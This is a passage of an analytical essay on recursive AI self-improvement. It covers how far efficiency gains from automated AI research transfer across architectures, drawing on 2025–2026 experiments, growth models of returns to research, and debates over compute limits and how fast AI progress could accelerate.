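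These models date from early 2025, and newer ones do much better at related work. The AI company Prime Intellect reported in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) that two agents had beaten the human baseline in a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. Contestants in this version can change the optimizer, the schedules, the starting weights and some other settings. The agents did about 10,000 runs. The better one, which used Claude Opus 4.7, needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline.

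A critic on X, whose posts appear on the aggregator Trendshift, called this misleading. The agents had internet access, and according to the critic, nearly all of their gains came from human records and from changes that other people had submitted but the organizers hadn't yet accepted, while none of the agents' own new ideas had worked. This is a serious objection to calling the work original research. It is still a rather impressive example of transfer, because the agents could read other people's improvements, build them into their own program and combine them, which Yudkowsky expected to be difficult for AIs with different code. The task was easier than the one he had in mind, though, since all of these programs train the same transformer.

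### Details that depend on other details

Prime Intellect later repeated the experiment without internet access in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, where 18 models made 153 attempts, some lasting more than a week. The agents started from a program that needed 3,290 steps and knew only that a better method existed. The best human result was 2,600 steps. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, about 82 percent of the human reduction, and Claude Opus 5 came second with about 54 percent. GPT-5.5, which had beaten the human baseline in May with access to other people's work, managed only 8 percent. It had less time than in May, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result gives the critic's argument some support.

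To guard against lucky results, Prime Intellect required an agent claiming a record to train its version eight times from fixed random seeds. The average loss had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce only about once in a thousand tries. An improvement could still pass this test if it helped only this model on this text, and the company isn't confident that methods found this way would work in larger models.

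The strongest agents kept retesting their earlier conclusions. After adding an improvement, they removed the older ones one at a time and dropped any that no longer helped. Kimi K3 deleted two components that had led to its previous record, because a new normalization step had made them useless. Opus 5 set a new record by returning to a setting it had already tuned before the recipe changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. Weaker agents often rejected an idea after one failed run, sometimes because of a bug in their own code.

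These cases are some of the clearest evidence that the value of a detail depends on the details around it. They all involved the same transformer, and only the optimizer and training settings changed. A new architecture would presumably disrupt many more of these dependencies. But the same agents could reduce the damage by automatically retesting and retuning the whole set of improvements. If they had enough compute to find out which ones still help, the improvements wouldn't all have to transfer unchanged.

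None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The successful ingredients all resembled published ones, and most models found the same ideas.

### Searching for new architectures

Xu and colleagues had an AI system, ASI-ARCH, redesign the core of a model. It started from DeltaNet, the predecessor of Gated DeltaNet. DeltaNet is a recurrent design that corrects its memory at each token. One part of the system proposed a new design and wrote the code, another trained the model and fixed errors, and a third analyzed the results for the next attempt. The system could also look up about 150 notes that the team had drawn from roughly 100 research papers. The training text and basic setup stayed the same.

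Training every design at full size would have cost too much, so the search had several stages:

1. Train 1,773 designs with 20 million parameters on 1 billion tokens, and score each on its loss, its test results and a grade from a language model that judges originality and quality. About 1,350 beat DeltaNet and passed the other checks.
2. Train about 150 of these with 340 million parameters, again on 1 billion tokens. The team counted 105 as better than the best existing designs under its own test conditions.
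3. Train the top five with 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens, and add six tests that had played no part in the search.

The system also discarded any model whose loss was more than 10 percent below DeltaNet's, because a loss that low usually meant a bug was letting the model see the words it was supposed to predict.

The table gives average accuracy in percent for the largest models.

| Design | Eight tests used in the search | Six new tests |
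|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 |
| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 |
| Average of the five discovered designs | 56.53 | 45.03 |
| Best discovered design | 57.28 | 44.99 |

Averaged over all 14 tests, the best new design beat DeltaNet by 0.97 points, nearly three times Mamba2's lead of 0.34. However, its lead was 1.52 points on the tests used in the search and only 0.25 on the new ones. The average lead of the five designs fell by more than half, from 0.77 to 0.29, though Xu and colleagues regard the remaining gain as evidence against overfitting. The search may not explain the whole drop, because Mamba2, which people designed without these tests, also beat DeltaNet on the first set and did slightly worse than it on the second. The new tests may be less sensitive to such differences.

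Individual test scores can also move by several points when only the random seed changes, as they did in Allen-Zhu's tests. In the ASI-ARCH results, Gated DeltaNet scores 6.6 points below DeltaNet on one set of yes-or-no questions, which is enough to explain its whole deficit on the first group of tests. Differences of a few tenths of a point between averages are therefore weak evidence.

The new designs also trained more slowly, processing 18 to 32 percent fewer tokens per second than DeltaNet on the same hardware, and used more memory. Xu and colleagues consider the speeds comparable in practice. But if DeltaNet had trained for as long as the new designs, instead of on the same text, it would have processed 1.2 to 1.5 times as many tokens, which could have erased some or all of their lead.

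ASI-ARCH is the only one of these recent systems with a reported test of its discoveries in other kinds of model. The system summarized what the 105 best designs had in common as a set of rules, mostly about gating, routing information and keeping training stable. It then used them to write new versions of three other recurrent designs with 340 million parameters. Average accuracy rose by 2.05 points in gated linear attention (GLA), 0.35 in Mamba2 and 0.14 in HGRN2.

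Allen-Zhu found the same ordering for Canon layers, which helped GLA much more than Mamba2. Here, GLA started more than 2 points behind the other two designs, and its new version almost caught up with them. Xu and colleagues think GLA gained most because its structure resembles DeltaNet's, and that the other two already had parts that do similar work. If so, the low transfer does little harm, as with Canon layers.

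The test has some weaknesses. Some of the smaller gains may be luck, because the system wrote several versions for each design and the results are for a selected one. DeltaNet's rule for correcting its memory was difficult to move to the other designs. All four designs are recurrent in the broad sense, and the team didn't try the rules in a transformer.

Xu and colleagues used an AI model to trace where the components in the best designs came from. It traced about half to the human papers and 45 percent to the system's analysis of its own experiments, and classified under 7 percent as original. The best designs relied heavily on gates and small convolutions, while more exotic components appeared mostly in the other designs. A search that draws mainly on familiar components may find improvements that transfer relatively well, because researchers have already used those components in several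 designs.

*ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends the approach from architectures to training data and training algorithms, where there is more reason to expect improvements to transfer. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (October 2026) describes a search that found a new recurrent design after testing only 63 candidates. The design adds a list of numbers to the usual memory matrix. The list holds information that is useful for every query, and it learns first, so the matrix only has to correct the remaining error. The researchers report that the design kept its advantage at about 1.3 billion parameters, a larger scale than the search used. They compared it with three related recurrent designs, which tests its quality but not whether its new component would help in a different family of architectures.

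### Changes to agents and low-level code

Some self-improving systems rewrite the programs around a model without changing the model itself. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) introduces a coding agent of the same name that edits its own code. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it keeps an archive of earlier versions and creates new agents from them. The search can therefore follow several branches at once, including those from weaker versions that may lead to better ones later.

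Changes to an agent's tools don't depend directly on the architecture of the underlying model. If an agent writes itself a better tool for editing files, any model that can call the tool could in principle use it, whether the model is a transformer or a recurrent network. The benefit could still vary, because one model may need help with mistakes that another rarely makes. A system that improved mainly by improving its tools could switch to a model with a different architecture and keep most of its improved code.

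Transfer to other tasks may be harder. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that the Darwin Gödel Machine decides what to improve next using a fixed procedure that its developers wrote by hand for coding tests. This limits how well it can improve itself in other fields. In the *Hyperagents* system, the agent can also rewrite this procedure.

By contrast, when AI systems speed up low-level code for AI chips, the gains carry over only to designs that use the same operation on the same chip. The same is true of code that people write. METR mentions AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, among the AI systems that have sped up such code.

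Anthropic's best-known figure for AI-run optimization also comes from a narrow task. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test that the company gives to each new model. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52x. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

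The task stayed the same, so the rise from 3x to 52x reflects better models. But Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it isn't a real-world training speed-up. According to Prime Intellect, the test runs on ordinary processors, not on the graphics chips that developers use for large models. The task measures how well an AI can optimize one program and doesn't test the result on another model, scale or architecture. A high score suggests that Claude could quickly optimize the code for a new architecture, which would make switching easier, but the old code might be of no use there.

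Another experiment described by Anthropic did include a test at larger scale. Claude-based agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. On the scoring scale, 0 percent was the weak model's own performance and 100 percent was that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents reached 97 percent over a combined 800 hours, for about $18,000 in compute. However, the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models". The experiment was in safety research, not training efficiency, but it shows that a nearly perfect score on a small, well-defined problem can leave much of the larger problem unsolved.

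### Making transfer part of the search

Most of these systems improve one design and never have to show that their changes work in another.

| Search | What the AI could change | What stayed fixed | Test in another kind of design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch on nanochat | Details of the model, optimizer and training loop | Training text | None; the changes helped a transformer with twice as many layers |
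| Prime Intellect's agents | Optimizer, schedules, starting weights and some settings | A transformer with 124 million parameters and its training text | None |
| ASI-ARCH | The layers of a recurrent model | Training text and basic setup | Three other recurrent designs, but no transformer |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | The underlying language model | Not directly relevant, since the search doesn't alter the model |
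| Anthropic's speed-up task | Code that trains one small model | The goal and the correctness checks | None |

Testing changes in other designs after the search has found them would take fairly little extra compute. The three stages of ASI-ARCH's search used about 1.1 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token. Trying ten promising changes in three other designs, at the scale of the second stage, would take 30 more runs and add about 6 percent to that total. Testing every candidate in three more designs during the first stage would add nearly 60 percent, but the search could then favor changes that help in all of them.

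Nanochat already has a similar rule for scale, which requires a change to work at every depth. A system that expected to replace its own architecture would have good reason to require that changes work across architectures too. A developer who only wants a better version of the current model has much less reason to do so, because the rule would reject changes that help only that model.

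## What partial transfer does to the speed of self-improvement

When a system improves its own software, the same chips can do more research, but each further improvement takes more research to find. In growth models, the balance between these two effects determines whether progress speeds up or fades. These models usually represent software as a single quantity that never falls, so they leave out how a change of architecture could wipe out some earlier gains.

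### When progress speeds up and when it fades

Forethought illustrates the two effects with a toy model in which the number of chips is fixed and AIs do all the research. At first the chips run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, while the number of researchers only doubles.

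Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, which two researchers write in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by half each time, every doubling takes 75 percent as long as the one before. The times add up to eight months, at which point efficiency in the model becomes infinite, though real software would reach physical limits first.

The difference between these cases comes down to the returns to software research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. Let S be efficiency and R cumulative research, both starting at 1. Then S = R^r. With a fixed number of chips, AIs do research at a rate proportional to S, so R rises by c·S per month, where c is the starting pace. Combining the two, efficiency grows at a proportional rate of

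r·c·S^(1 − 1/r).

If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as S rises. If r is below 1, growth slows down, and if r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, which is 35 percent longer when r is 0.7 and 37 percent shorter when r is 3.

Progress can be fast even as it slows down. If the first doubling of software efficiency took a month and r was 0.7, software would become about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year. Forethought thinks this may be similar to the yearly improvement in leading AI systems today from better software, better chips and higher spending combined.

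### Estimates of r

Forethought relied mainly on Epoch AI, which had compared gains in efficiency with growth in research effort for several kinds of software. For image recognition, the central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4. The other central estimates were 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard type of optimization problem), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once.

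Forethought raised these figures to a best guess of about 1 to 4, for two reasons. Better prompting, fine-tuning and faster running of finished models combine with better training, which might as much as double r. New abilities that don't show up as efficiency might double it again. But researchers made all the measured gains while their supply of compute was growing, and the extra compute may account for some of those gains. Forethought therefore lowered its guess to about 0.5 to 2 for the case where hardware stays fixed.

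Within that range, progress could slow down or speed up. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and if r is 2, it takes about 71 percent as long. The value of r would also change over time, since it must eventually fall to zero as software approaches its physical limit. Forethought sees no reason why that limit should lie just above human ability.

The evidence behind the range is fairly weak. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of researchers, although the average skill of researchers may have changed. The image-recognition estimate is for training efficiency, whereas the toy model depends on the efficiency of running finished models.

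### If every redesign loses part of the gains

An example with hypothetical numbers shows how partial transfer affects these figures. Suppose r would be 1.2 if every gain survived, but the system regularly redesigns itself and keeps only 75 percent of each doubling. Research that would have produced 1.2 doublings now produces 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9, so the effective r is 0.9 and progress fades instead of accelerating.

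The two cases look fairly similar at first, so an observer who saw only the first few doublings would find it hard to tell which applied. If the first doubling takes a month in both, eight doublings take 5.5 months at an r of 1.2 and 10.6 months at 0.9. Twenty doublings, a roughly millionfold gain, take 8.3 months at 1.2 and 3.8 years at 0.9.

In general, progress accelerates only if the share of each gain that survives is greater than 1/r.

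| r with full transfer | r if 75% survives | r if 50% survives | Share that must survive for acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.35 | Impossible |
| 1.2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | More than 83% |
| 1.4 | 1.05 | 0.70 | More than 71% |
| 2.0 | 1.50 | 1.00 | More than 50% |
| 3.0 | 2.25 | 1.50 | More than 33% |

Poor transfer therefore matters most when r is only slightly above 1, a value well within Forethought's range. If r is below 1, self-improvement fades anyway, and poor transfer makes it fade sooner. If r is 3, self-improvement accelerates even with heavy transfer losses.

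The illustration probably exaggerates the loss in some respects. If an estimate of r comes from a period when a field changed architectures, it already includes the resulting losses, so subtracting them again would count them twice. Future redesigns would lower r only if they became more frequent or lost more of the earlier improvements than past redesigns did. A single redesign sets the system back once without changing r. A system that has already found an improvement may also need much less research to find its equivalent in the new design.

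In another respect the illustration is too mild, because it assumes that each gain is at risk only once. If every redesign erased 25 percent of all accumulated doublings, a system that found four doublings between redesigns could never have more than 16. Its total would approach 16, fall to about 12 at the next redesign, and climb back toward 16, unless the new designs brought large advantages of their own.

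*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) includes a similar loss in a full growth model. The model's central quantity is a reproduction number, χ·a/σ, where a is how strongly better AI would raise later research productivity if nothing were lost, χ is the share of that effect that reaches the next system, and σ is how quickly further research becomes harder. Gains build on each other when the number is above 1. In one example, a is 3, σ starts at 2 and χ starts at 0.5, so the number starts at 0.75. If the full effect reached the next system, it would start at 1.5. All these values are illustrative, and χ also covers losses unrelated to architecture, such as good ideas that fail a safety check or that nobody uses.

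The model also includes a delay between finding an improvement and using it in research. This delay limits how fast gains can multiply, however much research a developer does. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of half a year, a small gain takes at least ten months to double. A change of architecture could therefore slow the loop both by lowering the share of gains that survives and by making everyone wait for a new model to train.

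Transfer between rivals can speed up the whole field even if each developer's own loop is too weak to accelerate. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8 alone, and each gains 0.3 from the other's improvements. Together they reach 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1 needed for acceleration. In Burtsev's scenarios, three laboratories that share freely take 2.8 years to get from human-level AI to far beyond it, while three that share little take 6.1 years, even though the first group puts in 20 percent less effort. Incompatible architectures would move the field closer to the second scenario.

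### The cost of switching architectures once

Suppose a system has accumulated ten doublings of efficiency, five general and five specific to its architecture. A new architecture adds two doublings of its own but can use only the five general ones. It therefore starts with seven doublings, three fewer than the design it is meant to replace, which makes it an eighth as efficient.

If researchers then improve the new design by two doublings a year and nobody improves the old one, the new design catches up in 3/2 = 1.5 years. If the old design still gains one doubling a year, the gap shrinks by one doubling a year and the new design catches up in 3 years. If both improved at the same rate, the new design would never catch up.

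If AI makes all research ten times as fast, the wait shrinks from 3 years to 3.6 months. The amount of progress lost stays the same, however, because the old design still gains three doublings during the wait. Someone worried about how soon very capable AI might arrive should care mainly about the 3.6 months. But a company that competes with users of the old design would be behind for all of that time, which is a long time when research moves that fast.

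Scarce compute limits this effect. Suppose each doubling takes 6 months, half spent thinking and writing code and half spent waiting for experiments on a fixed number of chips. If AI makes only the thinking and coding ten times as fast, each doubling still takes 3.3 months.

| What becomes ten times as fast | Wait if the old design stands still | Wait if the old design keeps improving |
|---|---|---|
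| Nothing | 18 months | 36 months |
| Thinking and coding only | 9.9 months | 19.8 months |
| All research, including experiments | 1.8 months | 3.6 months |

Even if thinking took no time, the two waits could not fall below 9 and 18 months. A developer that keeps improving both designs may also have to divide its chips between them, which would slow progress on both.

The system can keep running on the old design while it develops the new one, and switch once the new design is ahead. If it switched before the new design had caught up, its chips could support only an eighth as many AI researchers, which would severely slow its research. Being able to wait is a good reason to doubt that poor transfer would halt self-improvement. More likely, the system would keep its old architecture for longer and switch only when it found something much better or when the old design had little room left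 to improve.

### How much experiments limit research

The table is based on the assumption that experiments take up half the time, but nobody knows the real proportion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to the final training of released models. They also describe an inconclusive attempt to measure how far extra researchers can make up for missing compute. A company could measure this by randomly giving some teams more people and others more chips, but the experiment would be expensive.

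Forethought suggests several ways around a shortage of chips. As training becomes more efficient, each experiment takes fewer chips, so the same supply allows more experiments. AI researchers with plenty of time could catch bugs before a run starts, choose more informative experiments, and stop each run as soon as the result is clear. They could also work on improvements that need little compute, such as prompting and the programs around a model. And they could extrapolate from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

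The last of these workarounds, extrapolation, depends on improvements transferring between scales. It works well for designs whose behavior at different sizes researchers have already measured. But someone first has to train a new architecture at several sizes to learn how it scales, which uses up the compute that extrapolation was supposed to save. Compute limits and poor transfer therefore make each other worse when a system changes its architecture.

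The final training run takes time too, often months for the largest models. Forethought argues that this would delay an explosion but probably not prevent it. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer could use a factor of 3 to shorten the run and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful system. Each generation could then take less time than the last. Developers can also start a new architecture from a converted copy of the old model instead of from scratch, although such copies have often lost some of the original's abilities.

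### Advances that help only at large scale

Henry Josephson thinks compute limits would be more serious than this. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), he argues that the most valuable past advances show little or no benefit in small models. If so, AI researchers with a fixed number of chips could not recognize such advances or gain much from them.

Josephson's team tested several changes on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together gave a gain of about 3.5x. The team estimated from published work that the transformer itself gives a gain of 10x to 50x, but only at large scale. Attention layers that share keys and values also matter more at scale. Most models in 2019 were too small to need the memory these layers save, so hardly anyone noticed their value. Josephson also points to DeepSeek-V3.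 Its final training took 2.8 million chip-hours, while a comparable model from Meta took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. He thinks DeepSeek-V3's most important innovations work best at scale.

Josephson estimates that perhaps 99 percent of the historical gain came from advances that depend on compute. His own figures seem to support a lower share, about 65 to 76 percent on a log scale, because he credits these advances with a gain of 10x to 50x and other changes with 3.5x. He notes that nearly all the compute-dependent advances his team found were the transformer and some of its derivatives. Gundlach and colleagues also found in experiments that gains from the transformer grow with scale, but one invention and its derivatives are weak evidence for a general rule.

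Tom Davidson, a co-author of Forethought's analysis, objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He added that algorithmic progress had not slowed even though the world's supply of compute allowed fewer and fewer training runs at the largest scale. Josephson replied that an experiment on a few hundred modern chips is small for a leading company but far larger than anything researchers could do a few years ago, and perhaps large enough to reveal a compute-dependent advance. If he is right, a company with many chips could keep finding such advances for some time after its supply stopped growing, while a system confined to a few chips could not.

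Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of the problem with the formula

C = min(A, T)·T,

where C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T training compute. Suppose T is 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more, because there isn't enough compute to make use of the better algorithms. In such a world, an explosion in software would soon have to wait for chips.

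But they also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they expected more compute every year. Unlike some university laboratories, most had little reason to look for methods that make the best use of a fixed amount. An AI told to improve itself on fixed hardware would look for those methods. Past progress may therefore be a poor guide to how much room for improvement there is at a fixed scale. But the AI would have to search in a new direction, where some of its earlier gains might not help.

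### The case for brakes

In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, gives a different reason to expect slower progress. He is responding to *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which automated research speeds up AI progress first by 2x and eventually by 100x or more. Lambert thinks this could happen only if programming and computing efficiency were the main obstacles. In his experience, AI research consists largely of looking through data, building intuitions, and sometimes starting a big training run on little more than a feeling.

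Lambert's example comes from an open model called Tülu 3. A small set of artificial examples meant to teach the model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. This was unintended, and Lambert calls it a lucky find. He doubts that AI agents, which work by rapid trial and error toward a narrow target such as a lower loss, would make such discoveries or come up with the idea of training something like GPT-3. He also expects each change to matter less as AI systems grow more complex. GPT-4 answered questions with one set of weights, whereas later versions of ChatGPT also rely on search, memory and running code.

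Lambert adds that companies are too short of compute to let AI researchers use billions of dollars' worth of it freely, and that most of it goes to fairly low-risk improvements for the next model. He suggests testing his view by tracking the share of compute that companies put into research. If research strongly accelerated further research, that share would keep rising, so a falling share would support his view.

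One commenter, who thinks a rapid software explosion is likely, replied that *AI 2027* projects a speed-up of only about 5x from AIs that can do all the programming. The commenter would lower that to 3x. According to the commenter, the scenario reaches 25x only when AIs are better than humans at all of AI research, including the messy work with data. It also assumes that humans without AI help would need about five more years to get from the first stage to the second. If AIs can do everything that Lambert's colleagues do, the messiness of the work is no longer a reason for it to stay slow.

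The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long it would take to automate research judgment. Since Lambert wrote, at least one company has become more willing to spend compute on AI researchers. OpenAI said in July 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues, that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. But OpenAI didn't give the share itself, which could still be fairly small.

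If Lambert is right, automated research would at first produce more of the gains that a redesign destroys. AI agents most easily find improvements that are easy to check, such as faster low-level code, but these are also among the most closely tied to one setup. Better data should help many architectures, but producing it takes the kind of judgment that Lambert thinks AIs lack.

Such gains can also run out. Cunningham and colleagues show how AI help with only part of the work can speed up growth briefly. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Training then needs 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505 of the original compute, so overall efficiency only about doubles. Further work on the improved half barely raises overall efficiency until somebody improves the other half.

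### Would a successor to language models need many details?

All of this assumes that a new architecture starts at a disadvantage, but Byrnes doesn't expect that of the next big change in AI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that researchers have yet to discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and he cites the human brain as evidence that one exists. He expects that once someone finds it, a far more powerful and efficient kind of AI will emerge suddenly and in one place.

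*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the underlying dispute as one between two schools of thought. The first, which includes Byrnes, holds that once people try to do something in machine learning, they soon get close to the best performance that their data and hardware allow. The second holds that a new method leaves room for a very large number of improvements, which take many thousands of person-years to find and together raise efficiency by several orders of magnitude. As an example of the argument, Byrnes points to comments that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made on Byrnes's earlier essay.

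Greenblatt expects the transition to extremely capable AI to take between six months and a few years, with some chance of closer to a decade. He says this doesn't depend much on whether language models themselves can reach that level. He thinks people would build incomplete, weaker versions of a new approach before the full one, and its advantages would arrive gradually as they worked out the details.

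In the switching example, suppose a new approach will eventually add 12 doublings to the five general ones. If all 12 come with the central idea, the new design starts at 17 doublings, compared with the old design's 10, and losing the old design's special tricks hardly matters. A small group could then be far ahead before anyone else knew, as Byrnes expects. If only two come with the idea and researchers still have to find the details that provide the other ten, the new design starts at 7. That is closer to Greenblatt's view, in which the discoverer would have a long period of development ahead and others could notice and copy the idea during it.

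Byrnes thinks the history of language models supports his side, because he attributes less than a tenfold gain since 2018 to changes in the core algorithm beyond the transformer. He doesn't consider the analogy strong evidence, though. The same history contains large gains from better data, which he sets aside because he expects the new kind of AI not to depend on training data for its abilities. Readers who doubt this have less reason to accept his conclusion. One commenter argued that if a much better core algorithm were within reach, some of the many alternatives to the transformer should have clearly surpassed it by now. Another replied that the alternatives might all share a limit of the general approach.

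A large number of details would not necessarily make progress slow. In the *AI 2027* scenario, a fifth of a company's compute runs the equivalent of about 8 million human researchers, who would supply 8,000 person-years of work in less than nine hours. If the details still took months or years to work out, the delay would have to come from running experiments. Byrnes has another reason to expect fast progress. He guesses that one ordinary gaming chip would be enough to train human-level AI of the new kind, so a company with thousands of chips could run thousands of full-size experiments at once. If a single experiment instead requires a large data center, even researchers who agree with him about the simple core should expect a slower transition.

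### Signs of acceleration in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether today's feedback is strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself. They multiplied together the returns to research (which correspond to r), the effect of more capable AI on research productivity, and the effect of better software on capability. The loop sustains acceleration if the product is greater than 1.

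They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and rises about 4.5 points when effective compute doubles. They assume that algorithms improve threefold a year while research inputs also triple, which puts the returns to research at 1. Under these assumptions, the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

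The estimate of the current figure is based on the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9 percent per point. A rate of 15 percent per point would have meant roughly a ninefold gain. The fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it is self-reported and covers only engineering tasks, which are just part of research. But the effect per point seems to be rising, so the average over the period may understate the current effect.

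The conclusion that feedback is still too weak depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. The paper cites other figures for this rate, which give very different thresholds if its remaining assumptions stay the same.

| Assumed yearly gain from algorithms | Returns to research | Rise in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x (Gundlach and colleagues, at small scale) | 0.37 | 42% |
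| 3x (the paper's choice) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10x (Ho's guess for all of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

At 10x a year, the current 9 percent would already exceed the threshold, although research inputs may also have grown faster over the period the 10x figure covers. At 1.5x, which may be closer to what a system with little compute could achieve, 9 percent would be far below the threshold. The calculation is more useful for showing which numbers matter than for judging whether self-sustaining acceleration has begun.

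Other measures from 2026 suggest that AI helps substantially, but they don't settle the question either. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. When Anthropic compared its models' choices of the next research step with its staff's, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for models released in 2025.

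However, when METR let an AI agent optimize the training of a small language model, the agent found its first improvements cheaply but nearly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Human contributors kept finding improvements for longer. This result comes from a single run on one task. If it is typical, giving AIs that do research more chips would soon bring little benefit unless the AIs also became better.

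Partial transfer would raise the threshold in this calculation too. If a system kept only three-quarters of each software gain, the threshold would rise from 15 percent to about 20 percent per point. None of the 2026 measures accounts for this loss, because they measure how much AI helps with current systems, not how much of that work would carry over to a new architecture.
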